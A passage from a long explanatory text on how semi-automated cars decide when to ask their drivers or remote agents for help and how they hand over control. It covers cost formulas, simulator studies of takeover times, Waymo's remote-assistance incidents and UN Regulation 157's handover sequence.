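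Feng's paper synthesizes earlier research and does not test such a car. Feng notes that conversation on a test track changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but has not been shown to affect takeovers. To test for this effect, Feng proposes experiments that assign prompts at random, record when the car stayed silent, and test readiness models on prompting styles that were not in their training data. Otherwise, talking to the driver might seem to help only because the car talked mostly in easy situations or to responsive people. Most of this work concerns Level 3, where the driver may watch a film. At Level 2, the car would have to question the driver before a failure that it may not be able to predict.

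## Asking for the right help at the right time

A car that has estimated its own risk and the driver's readiness still has to decide whether to interrupt the driver. Interrupting can do harm. If the car asks for help near some traffic cones, a driver who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel may steer into the next lane, when the software would have passed the cones safely without help.

### When a request is worth making

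Let *p* be the chance of a crash if the car continues alone, and *q* the chance of a crash if it asks this particular driver now. Let *C* be the cost of a crash and *k* the cost of interrupting. Continuing has an expected cost of *pC*, and asking has an expected cost of *qC* + *k*, so asking is worthwhile when

$$(p - q)\,C > k$$

In other words, the request has to reduce the chance of a crash by more than *k*/*C*. Suppose *p* is 0.02 and *k*/*C* is 0.001. The car should ask an attentive driver with a *q* of 0.005, because that would reduce the chance of a crash by 0.015, 15 times the reduction needed. It should not ask a distracted driver with a *q* of 0.05, who would make a crash two and a half times as likely.

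If a crash costs $100,000, the example's *k*/*C* of 0.001 puts the cost of one request at $100. That is a lot for a chime because *k* also has to cover the cry-wolf effect of unnecessary requests. The ratio *k*/*C* also sets a minimum risk for asking. When *p* is below *k*/*C*, even a perfect driver can't make the request worthwhile, because *q* cannot be less than zero.

The car can also slow down, which lowers *p* and gives the driver more time. The table compares the options using invented figures, with all costs as shares of *C*.

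| Action | Chance of a crash | Cost of interruption and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at speed | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Ask an attentive driver at speed | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Ask a distracted driver at speed | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Slow down without asking | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| Slow down, then ask the distracted driver | 0.002 | 0.0015 | 0.0035 |

Slowing down is better here than either continuing or asking at speed, even if the driver is attentive. It also lets a distracted driver help rather than add danger, because they have time to look up and understand the scene before they act. But if a lorry is close behind and slowing down only reduces the chance of a crash to 0.008, the total is 0.0085, and asking an attentive driver at speed becomes the better choice. Asking a distracted driver at speed is still the worst option.

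### From a fixed threshold to a plan

The simplest way to automate this decision is older than self-driving cars. In 1957 C. K. Chow published a rule for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of. The machine computes a probability for each possible answer *y* given the image *x*. If a correct answer costs nothing, it should reject the image when

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > \frac{\text{cost of rejecting}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

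If a misread character costs 20 times as much as a manual check, for example, the machine should hand a person every character it has more than a 5 per cent chance of misreading. The rule requires only the probabilities and the two costs. It assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that every manual check costs the same, whoever does it.

A car that uses a fixed cost of rejection treats every driver as equally ready. If engineers set *q* at 0.005 for everybody, the car asks for help whenever *p* exceeds 0.006. When *p* is 0.02, it will therefore ask even the distracted driver, which raises the chance of a crash to 0.05.

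Learning to defer, an approach that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named in a 2018 paper, takes the person's ability into account. Engineers train a model on past cases that include the input, the correct answer and what the person decided. The model learns to answer cases itself and to recognise which ones to leave to the person. If errors are equally serious whoever makes them and asking has no downside, the model should defer when the person is more likely than it is to be right about that case. This is the earlier formula with *k* set to zero.

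The training data are hard to collect for driving because a road recording usually shows what the driver did or what the car did in a given situation, but not both. Engineers can record both in a simulator. The basic method also assumes that people will perform as they did in the training data and that deferring to them does not change how they perform. Neither assumption is safe in a car, because a model trained on drivers who were watching the road will defer too readily to one who isn't, and a car that rarely defers gives its driver less reason to watch.

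Both methods decide one case at a time. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, treats asking for help as one step in a longer plan. The planner's model includes what the person can do, how uncertain the system is about the person's state, and the messages the two exchange. Zilberstein contrasts this with systems whose plans leave people out. The Curiosity rover on Mars, for instance, enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, then waits for engineers to work out what to do.

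One suitable model is a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, a system that cannot observe its situation directly assigns a probability to each possible state, updates those probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses actions to minimize expected long-run loss. The model's inputs are the possible states, the actions, the loss from each action, how each action changes the state, and how reliable the observations are. For a supervised car, the states would include whether the driver is attentive, and the actions would include sending a message.

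The earlier figures show what a message can be worth. Suppose the car puts the chance that its driver is attentive at 60 per cent. A takeover request would carry an average crash risk of 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.023, which is worse than continuing at 0.020. The car could instead ask the driver just to look at the road, at a cost of 0.0005. Assume that every attentive driver and three-quarters of the distracted ones then have their eyes up, and that all of these are as capable as an attentive driver. In nine cases out of ten the car can go on to request a takeover at a total cost of 0.006, and in the tenth it continues at 0.020. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.020 + 0.0005 = 0.0079, well under half the cost of continuing. (The assumption about capability is generous, given how many of the attentive-looking drivers in the Volvo experiments crashed.)

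Zilberstein also says the planner should first keep the system in a "live state", from which it can still reach its goal with human help, and only then try to reach that goal as efficiently as possible. A "strong" system stays in a safe state even if the person is slow or makes mistakes. To do so, it may have to override human actions that lead to a dead end, or idle to give the person more time to respond. A rover can idle by standing still, but a car on a motorway has to slow down or leave the lane, and even that may not be safe.

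This guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the person is. Zilberstein assumes that the person will eventually respond, but on the road that response may come too late. Zilberstein also notes that people's competence changes as they learn and that they take longer to switch tasks when tired. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test a planner on drivers.

### Requests smaller than a takeover

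With a takeover request, the driver has to take over all of the driving at once. Often the car lacks only one thing, such as a view past a lorry, and can keep steering while the driver supplies it. Zilberstein recalls two examples from Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving project. A car can ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but must obey a police officer signalling traffic to stop, and the technology of the time could not reliably handle either case. A person can usually recognise both at a glance.

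| Request | What the driver adds | What the car can do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | Attention before any hazard has appeared | Slow down and give a stronger alert |
| Confirm a lane change | A view of traffic that the sensors cannot see | Stay in its lane |
| Identify an object | Recognition of a bag, an animal or a signalling officer | Treat it as solid and brake |
| Choose between two paths | Judgement about the rules or a preference | Stop before the paths divide |

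The last column matters most for safety. If the car has an acceptable default, a slow answer only delays the car. Without one, a small question is effectively a takeover request with less warning, because the driver will have to take control if they don't answer in time.

### Asking the driver to look

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the smallest of these requests in a driving simulator in Munich. Participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town at 50 kilometres an hour (31 miles an hour). In one session, a gong and the words "Please monitor" came 12 seconds before each zebra crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, a takeover request followed with five seconds left before a collision. In another session, drivers got only the five-second takeover request.

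The 38 participants braked on average 1.86 seconds after the takeover request if they had first received a monitoring request telling them to look, and 2.30 seconds after it if they had not. Lu and colleagues calculate that braking hard for the extra 0.44 seconds takes a further 13 kilometres an hour off the car's speed. Many drivers put a hand on the wheel before the takeover request came, although the monitoring request did not require it. Participants also reported a lower workload with the monitoring request, and 31 of the 38 preferred the system that included it.

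Drivers rarely overreacted to the monitoring request. In 114 approaches to an empty crossing, they braked unnecessarily only once. Everybody with usable eye-tracking data looked up within four seconds, so a car with a cabin camera could have checked that the driver had looked up before it had to choose its next step. In seven of 68 cases, though, the driver had gone back to the game by the time the takeover request sounded.

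Part of the benefit must come from the longer warning, since one system gave drivers 12 seconds and the other gave them five. But monitoring requests make that longer warning possible, because the car can send them where trouble is likely, before it has detected any. For example, it can use a map to request attention ahead of a crossing, even if a pedestrian there is still hidden from its camera behind a bus stop.

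The final session tested what happens when the car fails to detect a hazard. The monitoring request came as usual and pedestrians stepped out, but no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. All three said they had relied on the takeover request, but they had been told it would come only if the system detected the event. The other drivers braked later and harder than they had at the previous crossing with pedestrians, although practice should have made them quicker.

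Every earlier pedestrian had come with a takeover request, so the drivers had learned to respond to the signal instead of the hazard. Perhaps a monitoring request should make clear that the driver may have to act without another prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest varying how often a takeover request follows a monitoring request, but they did not test this. Their drivers had to take over after two in every five monitoring requests, far more often than they would on a real journey past hundreds of empty crossings. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tijerina and colleagues in which frequent notices that needed no response produced a cry-wolf effect.

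### Asking the driver to decide

In cooperative driving experiments, the driver gives the car information or permission, and the car does the steering. In *Towards Cooperative Driving* (Walch, Sieber and colleagues, 2016), 32 people watched film trailers in a simulated car until it came to a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane. The car announced an unidentified obstacle and slowed from 80 to 40 kilometres an hour, which gave the driver 18 seconds. It then offered to turn off the road before the obstacle or hand over control, and in some trials it also offered to drive round the obstacle.

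Drivers took an average of 10 to 11 seconds to answer after the options appeared. Speaking took about a second longer than touching the screen, and a third option added roughly half a second. A four-second alert came before the options, so a typical answer used most of the 18 seconds. The design caused some of the delay, since at least one driver waited for the spoken message to finish before answering aloud.

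When the car's proposals were feasible, drivers accepted a proposal in 238 of 256 trials (93 per cent). In another 128 trials, a sign closed the side road and none of the proposals was legal. Drivers still accepted a proposal in 19 of those trials (15 per cent), and some had misread the sign. Participants said they had judged each situation before choosing, and most evidently had. But because drivers sometimes accept an illegal proposal, the car needs its own check on their answers.

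That check was essential in Walch, Woide and colleagues' later experiment, *Cooperative Overtaking* (2019), because a slower vehicle blocked the car's view of oncoming traffic on a country road. The car asked "Would you like to overtake?" and the driver, who had been doing a memory task on the screen, approved by touching a button. The car then pulled out by itself, and could cancel the manoeuvre if its sensors detected an oncoming vehicle as the view opened up.

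With no oncoming traffic, the 32 participants approved overtaking after about two and a half seconds. In the last trial, the car asked the same question when an oncoming vehicle was about 250 metres away. Only eight of the 32 waited for it to pass. Of the others, four cancelled the manoeuvre themselves, and the car cancelled it for the remaining 20. When the car cancelled, the oncoming vehicle was on average 75 metres away. If the two vehicles were still travelling at 70 and 100 kilometres an hour, they were about 1.6 seconds from meeting.

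The design of the experiment encouraged these mistakes. The car followed the slower vehicle at only 18 metres, a distance chosen to restrict the driver's view, and in the earlier trials there had never been oncoming traffic when the car asked its question. Some people may have approved only to get a better look, since they had seen that the car would pull back. Even so, the results show how people can get into the habit of saying yes to a familiar question. Drivers also checked less when the situation was harder. Only six of the 27 with usable data looked in the rear-view mirror when there was oncoming traffic.

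Small changes to the interface might help. Half the participants had to hold the button down until the car reached the other lane, and lifting a finger cancelled the manoeuvre. The median time to cancel this way was 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds for those who had to press a second time, although the comparison included only eight cancellations. The researchers recommend that the car ask earlier, from further back, and refuse approval from a driver who has not checked the traffic. *Should I stay or Should I go?* describes a "Sneak Peek" function that lets the driver move the car sideways to see past the vehicle in front before answering.

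### Asking someone who is not in the car

Waymo's driverless taxis send questions like these to people every day through a service the company calls remote assistance. Waymo gave its fullest public description of the service in a letter of 17 February 2026 to a US senator, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent trained for that type of request returns advice, such as a fact about the scene or a suggested path round an obstacle.

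The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the agents' advice. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo states that these requests are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at two miles an hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

According to the letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers. Asking early and cancelling later works well with a pool of waiting agents, because a cancelled request takes up almost none of their time. It works less well with a driver, who is fully interrupted as soon as the chime sounds, even if the car then cancels the request.

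Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, so the system depends on few cars needing an answer at the same time. The public cannot tell how close the system runs to its limit, because Waymo declined to disclose how often its cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none of them would disclose how often people help their cars.

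The limit became clear on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks an agent to confirm. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

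San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account in its summary of a March 2026 hearing. It says that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times and that the cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That would be about half of the fleet Waymo reported for all its cities two months later, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

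An example with invented figures shows how quickly a backlog can grow. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If a power cut leads 1,000 cars to ask once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait more than four minutes for an answer. Each car's decision to ask may be sensible on its own, but *k* has risen for all of them, and a rule with a fixed cost of asking, like Chow's, ignores this.

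Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it was starting out and was now adapting them to its present scale. It planned to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check where the company once thought one was needed.

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident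 investigator, records no crash.

Senator Markey's report cites this case as reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That seems fair, since the software had stopped correctly and the wrong answer led it to give up a safe default. The report also raises the possibility that a slow connection was to blame. That seems less likely, because Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad, and the bus was standing still.

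### The same question at 70 miles an hour

A car on a motorway keeps approaching the hazard while it waits for its driver's answer, unlike a taxi that has stopped for a school bus. If the car used the timing from the 2016 experiment, with a four-second alert and an answer about ten and a half seconds later, it would travel roughly 450 metres at 70 miles an hour before getting the answer. If the answer was unusable or never came, the car would need another 160 metres or so to stop at a moderate rate of braking (3 metres per second squared). It would therefore have to start asking about 620 metres before the hazard, three times the sensor range of the simulated car in the overtaking study. At 30 miles an hour, 225 metres would be enough.

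Like spoken warnings, questions that take this long are practical at speed only for things the car knows about well in advance, from a map or traffic report. For anything its own sensors detect at 200 metres, the car should start braking first and ask while it slows, if it asks at all. A yes-or-no question takes less time than a list of options, but drivers still needed two and a half seconds to approve an overtake, and a car at 70 miles an hour travels 77 metres in that time.

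Fast roads are also difficult for robotaxis. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (2026) that California regulators banned the company's cars from the state's freeways in November, after incidents including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars to correct how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. A driver behind the wheel could often have interpreted the police signals immediately.

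In some respects the driver is a better person to ask than a remote agent. The driver can see the whole scene directly, hear a siren and feel the road surface. They also have only one car to help, so its request doesn't have to wait in a queue when a power cut makes many cars ask for help at once. But answering questions is a remote agent's whole job. Waymo trains and tests its agents on each type of request and recertifies them every six months, while a driver may get the same question twice a year with no practice in between.

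Two features of Waymo's system could still work in a supervised car. The system asks about one specific thing, and the software stays in control while it waits for an answer. The school bus case also suggests requiring stronger evidence for an answer that would cancel a safe default than for one that confirms it. If the driver says an object ahead is only a bag, the car might still slow down until its own sensors confirm this.

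In all the driver experiments described here, people could play games, watch trailers or do a memory task until the car prompted them. Frequent, well-timed questions in a Level 2 car could teach the driver to wait for the next question, but the car won't produce one during a silent failure.

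## Handing over control, and stopping safely if nobody takes it

A car that needs only a fact or a decision from its driver can keep steering while it waits for the answer. If the road ahead is outside its operating conditions, or a sensor fails, the driver has to take over all of the driving. The car then has to issue a takeover request early enough for the driver to react, hand over control smoothly, and stop by itself if nobody responds. Most research on handovers is about Level 3 cars, but a supervising driver in a Level 2 car goes through the same steps, often with less warning or none.

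### The steps of a handover

Suppose a man is reading his phone in a Level 3 car at 110 kilometres an hour (68 miles an hour) when the system detects a closed lane ahead. It issues a takeover request, with a chime and a picture of hands on a steering wheel. He looks up, puts the phone down, and moves his hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. He also has to work out the reason for the request and where the other vehicles are, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. After he acts, he may spend some seconds correcting his steering before the car runs steadily again.

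These steps overlap, and some are little more than reflexes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as the moment the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its travel.

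Takeover time is how long the driver needs to take control, and the time budget is how long the car gives them to do it. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 92 metres in a budget of three seconds, 214 metres in seven seconds and 306 metres in ten.

A driver who has made a first input has not necessarily regained situation awareness. Someone who swerves 1.5 seconds after the chime has an excellent takeover time, even if they swerve into a lorry they had not seen. The driver also has to finish the manoeuvre before the car reaches the hazard. With *T* for the takeover time, *M* for the time the manoeuvre takes and *B* for the time budget, a handover succeeds only if

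$$T + M \le B$$

and only if the driver chose the right manoeuvre. With a budget of seven seconds and a takeover time of three, the man with the phone has four seconds, or 122 metres, in which to brake or change lanes.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of measurements, with 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments and 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment whose takeover request was a 60-second countdown, so those drivers did not need to hurry.

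To isolate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of nothing | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
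| Looking at a fixed screen instead of no other task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

(An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.)

A handheld phone delays a driver's takeover far more than a dashboard screen does, because the driver has to put the phone down and move their arms. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels 41 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices at all if an urgent takeover request is possible.

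Urgency has an equally large effect. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was eight seconds away or less, or when the experimenters had told people to react as fast as they could. They averaged 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or it was at least 15 seconds away. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to respond from their motivation. People with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver is being careful.

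The same distinction may explain why age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people have slower simple reactions, but they may also be more cautious and less absorbed in a game or film. In Liang and colleagues' tables, one study found that older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, while another found almost no difference at any level of traffic.

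Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and 1.62 seconds at Level 2 when an urgent request with a sound comes during a hands-free visual task. The half-second difference is plausible because Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road.

### Why a longer budget can slow drivers and still help them

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how large a time budget should be. Their tables include an experiment by Gold and colleagues at 120 kilometres an hour, in which drivers took over after 2.10 seconds on average with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. The drivers with the longer budget took over later but had 4.11 seconds left for the manoeuvre instead of 2.90. A carmaker that compared only takeover times would wrongly choose the five-second budget.

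Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. It is poor when the budget is shorter than the driver needs, improves as the budget grows, and slowly declines once the extra time serves no purpose. If a request comes long before the driver can see any reason for it, they may take it for a false alarm. The decline also partly reflects inconvenience, because Liang and colleagues count comfort and efficiency as well as safety. The proposal is only qualitative so far, and nobody has measured where the curve peaks.

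They also calculated that, across ten experiments, the recommended budgets left an average of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This suggests that most of a good budget should be for understanding and manoeuvring. But the 6.00-second average is probably less informative than it looks, because in eight of the ten experiments the recommended budget was the longest, or the only one, that the researchers had tried. They might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them.

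### What simulators miss

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. In a simulator nobody can get hurt, which may make people slower to respond than they would be on a road. Other features of the experiments make people faster. Participants know that a request is likely within the hour, whereas a commuter might get one in several months. Most experiments also test each person under several conditions, and people's second takeover is on average a second faster than their first.

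Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. This is less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. The people in those cars were presumably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so the difference doesn't show that simulators make drivers seem slower than they are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulator results may be right about which conditions slow drivers down, even if the times are wrong.

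Some participants never responded, so the average takeover times exclude them. Even among those who respond, a few take much longer than the rest. The older drivers who took an average of 4.33 seconds after reading had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times with a long tail of slow responses, about 8 per cent of such drivers would still not have acted after seven seconds.

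With a ten-second budget, which is more than twice the average takeover time, the share falls to about 1 per cent. But roughly 16 per cent of these drivers would have less than four seconds left for the manoeuvre, and one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review found that drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below the experiment's chosen limit. None of these figures covers drivers who are asleep.

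### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments with distracted drivers, although several of the researchers who tested it thought it might be too short. The recommended budgets in Liang and colleagues' table run from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed figure can suit every driver and situation, and that the car should set the budget each time:

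$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

A car might predict that a driver with eyes on the road will need two seconds to take over, and add a four-second buffer. At 110 kilometres an hour, it would have to issue the request 183 metres before the hazard. For a driver who is reading in heavy traffic, it might predict four seconds and add six, so at the same speed it would have to issue the request 306 metres before the hazard. The prediction depends on driver monitoring, and the buffer has to allow for errors in the prediction as well as leave time for the manoeuvre.

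An adaptive request, like a question to the driver, works only for hazards that the car can identify well in advance, such as roadworks on a map. If the car's sensors first detect a barrier at 150 metres, a driver who is reading has 4.9 seconds, regardless of the lead time the formula gives.

*A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) compared fixed and varying time budgets for taking over, using 83 people in a simulator. One group always had seven seconds. The other two had four to six, depending on the situation and on whether it was their first drive. The situations were a stationary car on a motorway at 130 kilometres an hour, a motorway exit at 50, and a right turn at a country junction at 80, with a cyclist and a pedestrian in the side road. Seven seconds suited two of the three situations. In an earlier experiment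 by the same researchers, with simpler situations, drivers given eight seconds put off responding.

They included time to complete the manoeuvre in their budgets and propose a formula that also accounts for the driver's reaction time and experience. But every varying budget in the experiment was shorter than the fixed one, so the comparison shows more about the effect of having less time than about the value of adapting to the driver. A fairer test would give both groups the same average budget and vary it with need for only one group.

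In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), Gomaa, Engel and colleagues gave 37 people time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds for responding to takeover requests while they searched for targets on a screen or watched for red dots. They timed how long people took to press a button on the steering wheel. They recommend longer budgets for requests without an immediate hazard in complex surroundings, and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings. However, drivers could not see any hazard behind the request, and some waited until the budget ran out, apparently by choice, so a late press is weak evidence of how much time a person needed.

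Gomaa and colleagues also want requests to suit the individual. In a separate experiment with 29 people, they sorted participants into two groups by where they looked. The groups overlapped a good deal, with a separation score of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means completely distinct. This result only weakly supports building two kinds of warning, let alone one for each driver.

### Sound, vibration, pictures and scent

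A takeover request should never be a light or symbol alone, because a driver looking at a phone may miss it. Adding a second kind of signal seems to help more than adding a third. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, listed in Liang and colleagues' tables, people watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds when the request was only visual, 1.88 seconds when it also vibrated, and 1.95 seconds when sound was added to both.

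More detailed signals don't necessarily make drivers take over faster. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating the direction of the hazard had almost no effect on average takeover time. In Tanshi and Söffker's experiment, pictures showing where the hazard was made takeovers slower because people took time to read them. Such signals may still be worthwhile if they lead to a better manoeuvre, but the car has to allow extra time for reading them.

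The position of a visual warning matters too. Gomaa and colleagues showed the request either straight ahead, as a head-up display on the windscreen would, or on a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. People looked at the head-up position longer and more often, and many interrupted their task to check it. A driver who glances at the road is more likely to see a warning there, though one absorbed in a phone may miss it in either position.

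A staged warning gives the driver notice before the command to take over. Lu and colleagues tested this at zebra crossings, using monitoring requests as the early notice. The benefit they found is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' data, in which drivers responded half a second faster when they could anticipate a request.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, tried peppermint scent as the early stage of a takeover request. After 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, 18 people heard a beep telling them to take over. In some trials an experimenter was also cued to spray the scent, either at the same moment as the beep or three seconds earlier. Drivers reported smelling it in 8 of 13 trials with the simultaneous cue but only 2 of 8 with the early one. Technical faults left only 33 of the 54 planned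 trials usable, too few to rank the designs. In a pilot test, the scent took about three seconds to reach people. Scent is a poor early warning for a staged request because it may reach the driver at an unknown moment or not at all.

The driver's state when these signals come has more effect than the signals do. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend preparing drivers and extending the range of sensors rather than developing new kinds of alarm.

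### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the handover for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour (81 miles an hour). It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The current version took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a web page that tracks changes to the rules, lists four supplements up to June 2025. Their summaries mention lane changes, data recording, electrical interference and restarting the system, but no change to handover timings.

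When the car must request a takeover depends on the reason. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough that it still has room to stop if the driver never responds. It must make the request as soon as it detects a fault in itself or an event it could not know about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It must also request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

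| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both; switch off films and games on its own screens; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the warning stronger and include a vibration or a tug that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights |
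| Afterwards | Slow down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stop |

The distance from the start of the request to a standstill is the distance covered during the request plus the braking distance. With *v* for the speed, *B* for the length of the request and *a* for the rate of braking,

$$d = vB + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 306 metres in ten seconds and needs another 117 metres to stop. The system must therefore request a takeover at least 420 metres before a planned exit, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

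The sensor range that the rules require is never long enough to give the driver ten seconds' warning. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car's forward sensors must detect objects at least 150 metres away, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. The car can stop in time, because braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres. The rules therefore make the system responsible for all the driving until the driver takes over. If a stationary vehicle appears at the limit of sensor range, the system must brake for it rather than leave this to the driver. A Level 2 system has no such duty by definition, so its driver may get only about four seconds' warning.

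The rules also cover a driver who falls asleep. The car must detect at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it sounds a distinct warning, and after 15 seconds at most it issues a takeover request. If the car uses all of both intervals and starts braking ten seconds into the request, it stops about a minute after the driver fell asleep. At 110 kilometres an hour, it will have travelled 1.8 kilometres by then. This delay is acceptable only because the system can still drive competently, which nobody can assume of a Level 2 system outside its operating conditions.

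In a sudden and severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may skip the ten seconds and begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once.

### Passing the steering across

The transfer itself can cause a crash. On a bend, the system applies a constant force to keep the front wheels turned. If it lets go as soon as a hand touches the rim, the wheels begin to straighten and the car runs wide before the driver has taken up the load. If it holds on too firmly, the driver has to fight it. Shared steering avoids the sudden change by blending the two inputs for a few seconds:

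$$\delta = \alpha\,\delta_{\text{car}} + (1-\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{driver}}$$

Here *δ* is the resulting angle of the front wheels, and *α* is the system's share of the steering, which falls from 1 to 0 during the transfer. If the driver and the system steer toward roughly the same path, the car follows it smoothly and the driver feels their share of the steering gradually increase.

Blending the driver's and the system's steering inputs is dangerous when they conflict. Suppose the driver steers 4 degrees left to avoid a barrier that the system has not detected, while the system holds the wheels straight. Halfway through the transfer, with *α* at 0.5, the wheels turn only 2 degrees, and the car may hit the barrier. A firm movement of the wheel should therefore cut the system's share to zero at once, while a light touch should start the slower fade.

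Under UN Regulation 157, a steering input above a set force and duration overrides the system, and the threshold must take account of whether the driver is attentive. The regulation allows but doesn't require a steering aid to stay on after the system switches off and gradually withdraw its support, so that the driver gets used to steering again. It also lets the car weaken or block a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a startled pull towards the next lane. This protects a confused driver from their own mistake, but it can also overrule an alert driver if the sensors are wrong.

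A driver can still be confused about who is in control after the transfer. The driver may press the brake and assume that this has switched everything off, as it would with ordinary cruise control, while the car continues to steer. Or the system may switch off while the driver believes it is still working, as in SWOV's example of the distance-keeping system. If this happens with a system that steers, the car may be left with nobody steering it.

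Under the United Nations rules, braking switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. If the driver brakes without holding it, the car slows down, keeps steering and issues a takeover request. During a request, the car must confirm that the driver's eyes or head are directed at the road or the mirrors before it treats a hand on the wheel as a takeover. When the system does switch off, the display must change and, unless an audible request came first, the car must make a sound.

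The car is also not allowed to drop from Level 3 into a lower level of continuous assistance. Otherwise, a driver who has just taken over might find the car still steering and wrongly conclude that it was still monitoring the road. With the assistance off, a driver who lets go of the wheel will soon feel the car drift. The Volvo experiments showed that the gaze check is weaker protection than it may seem.

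### Stopping when nobody responds

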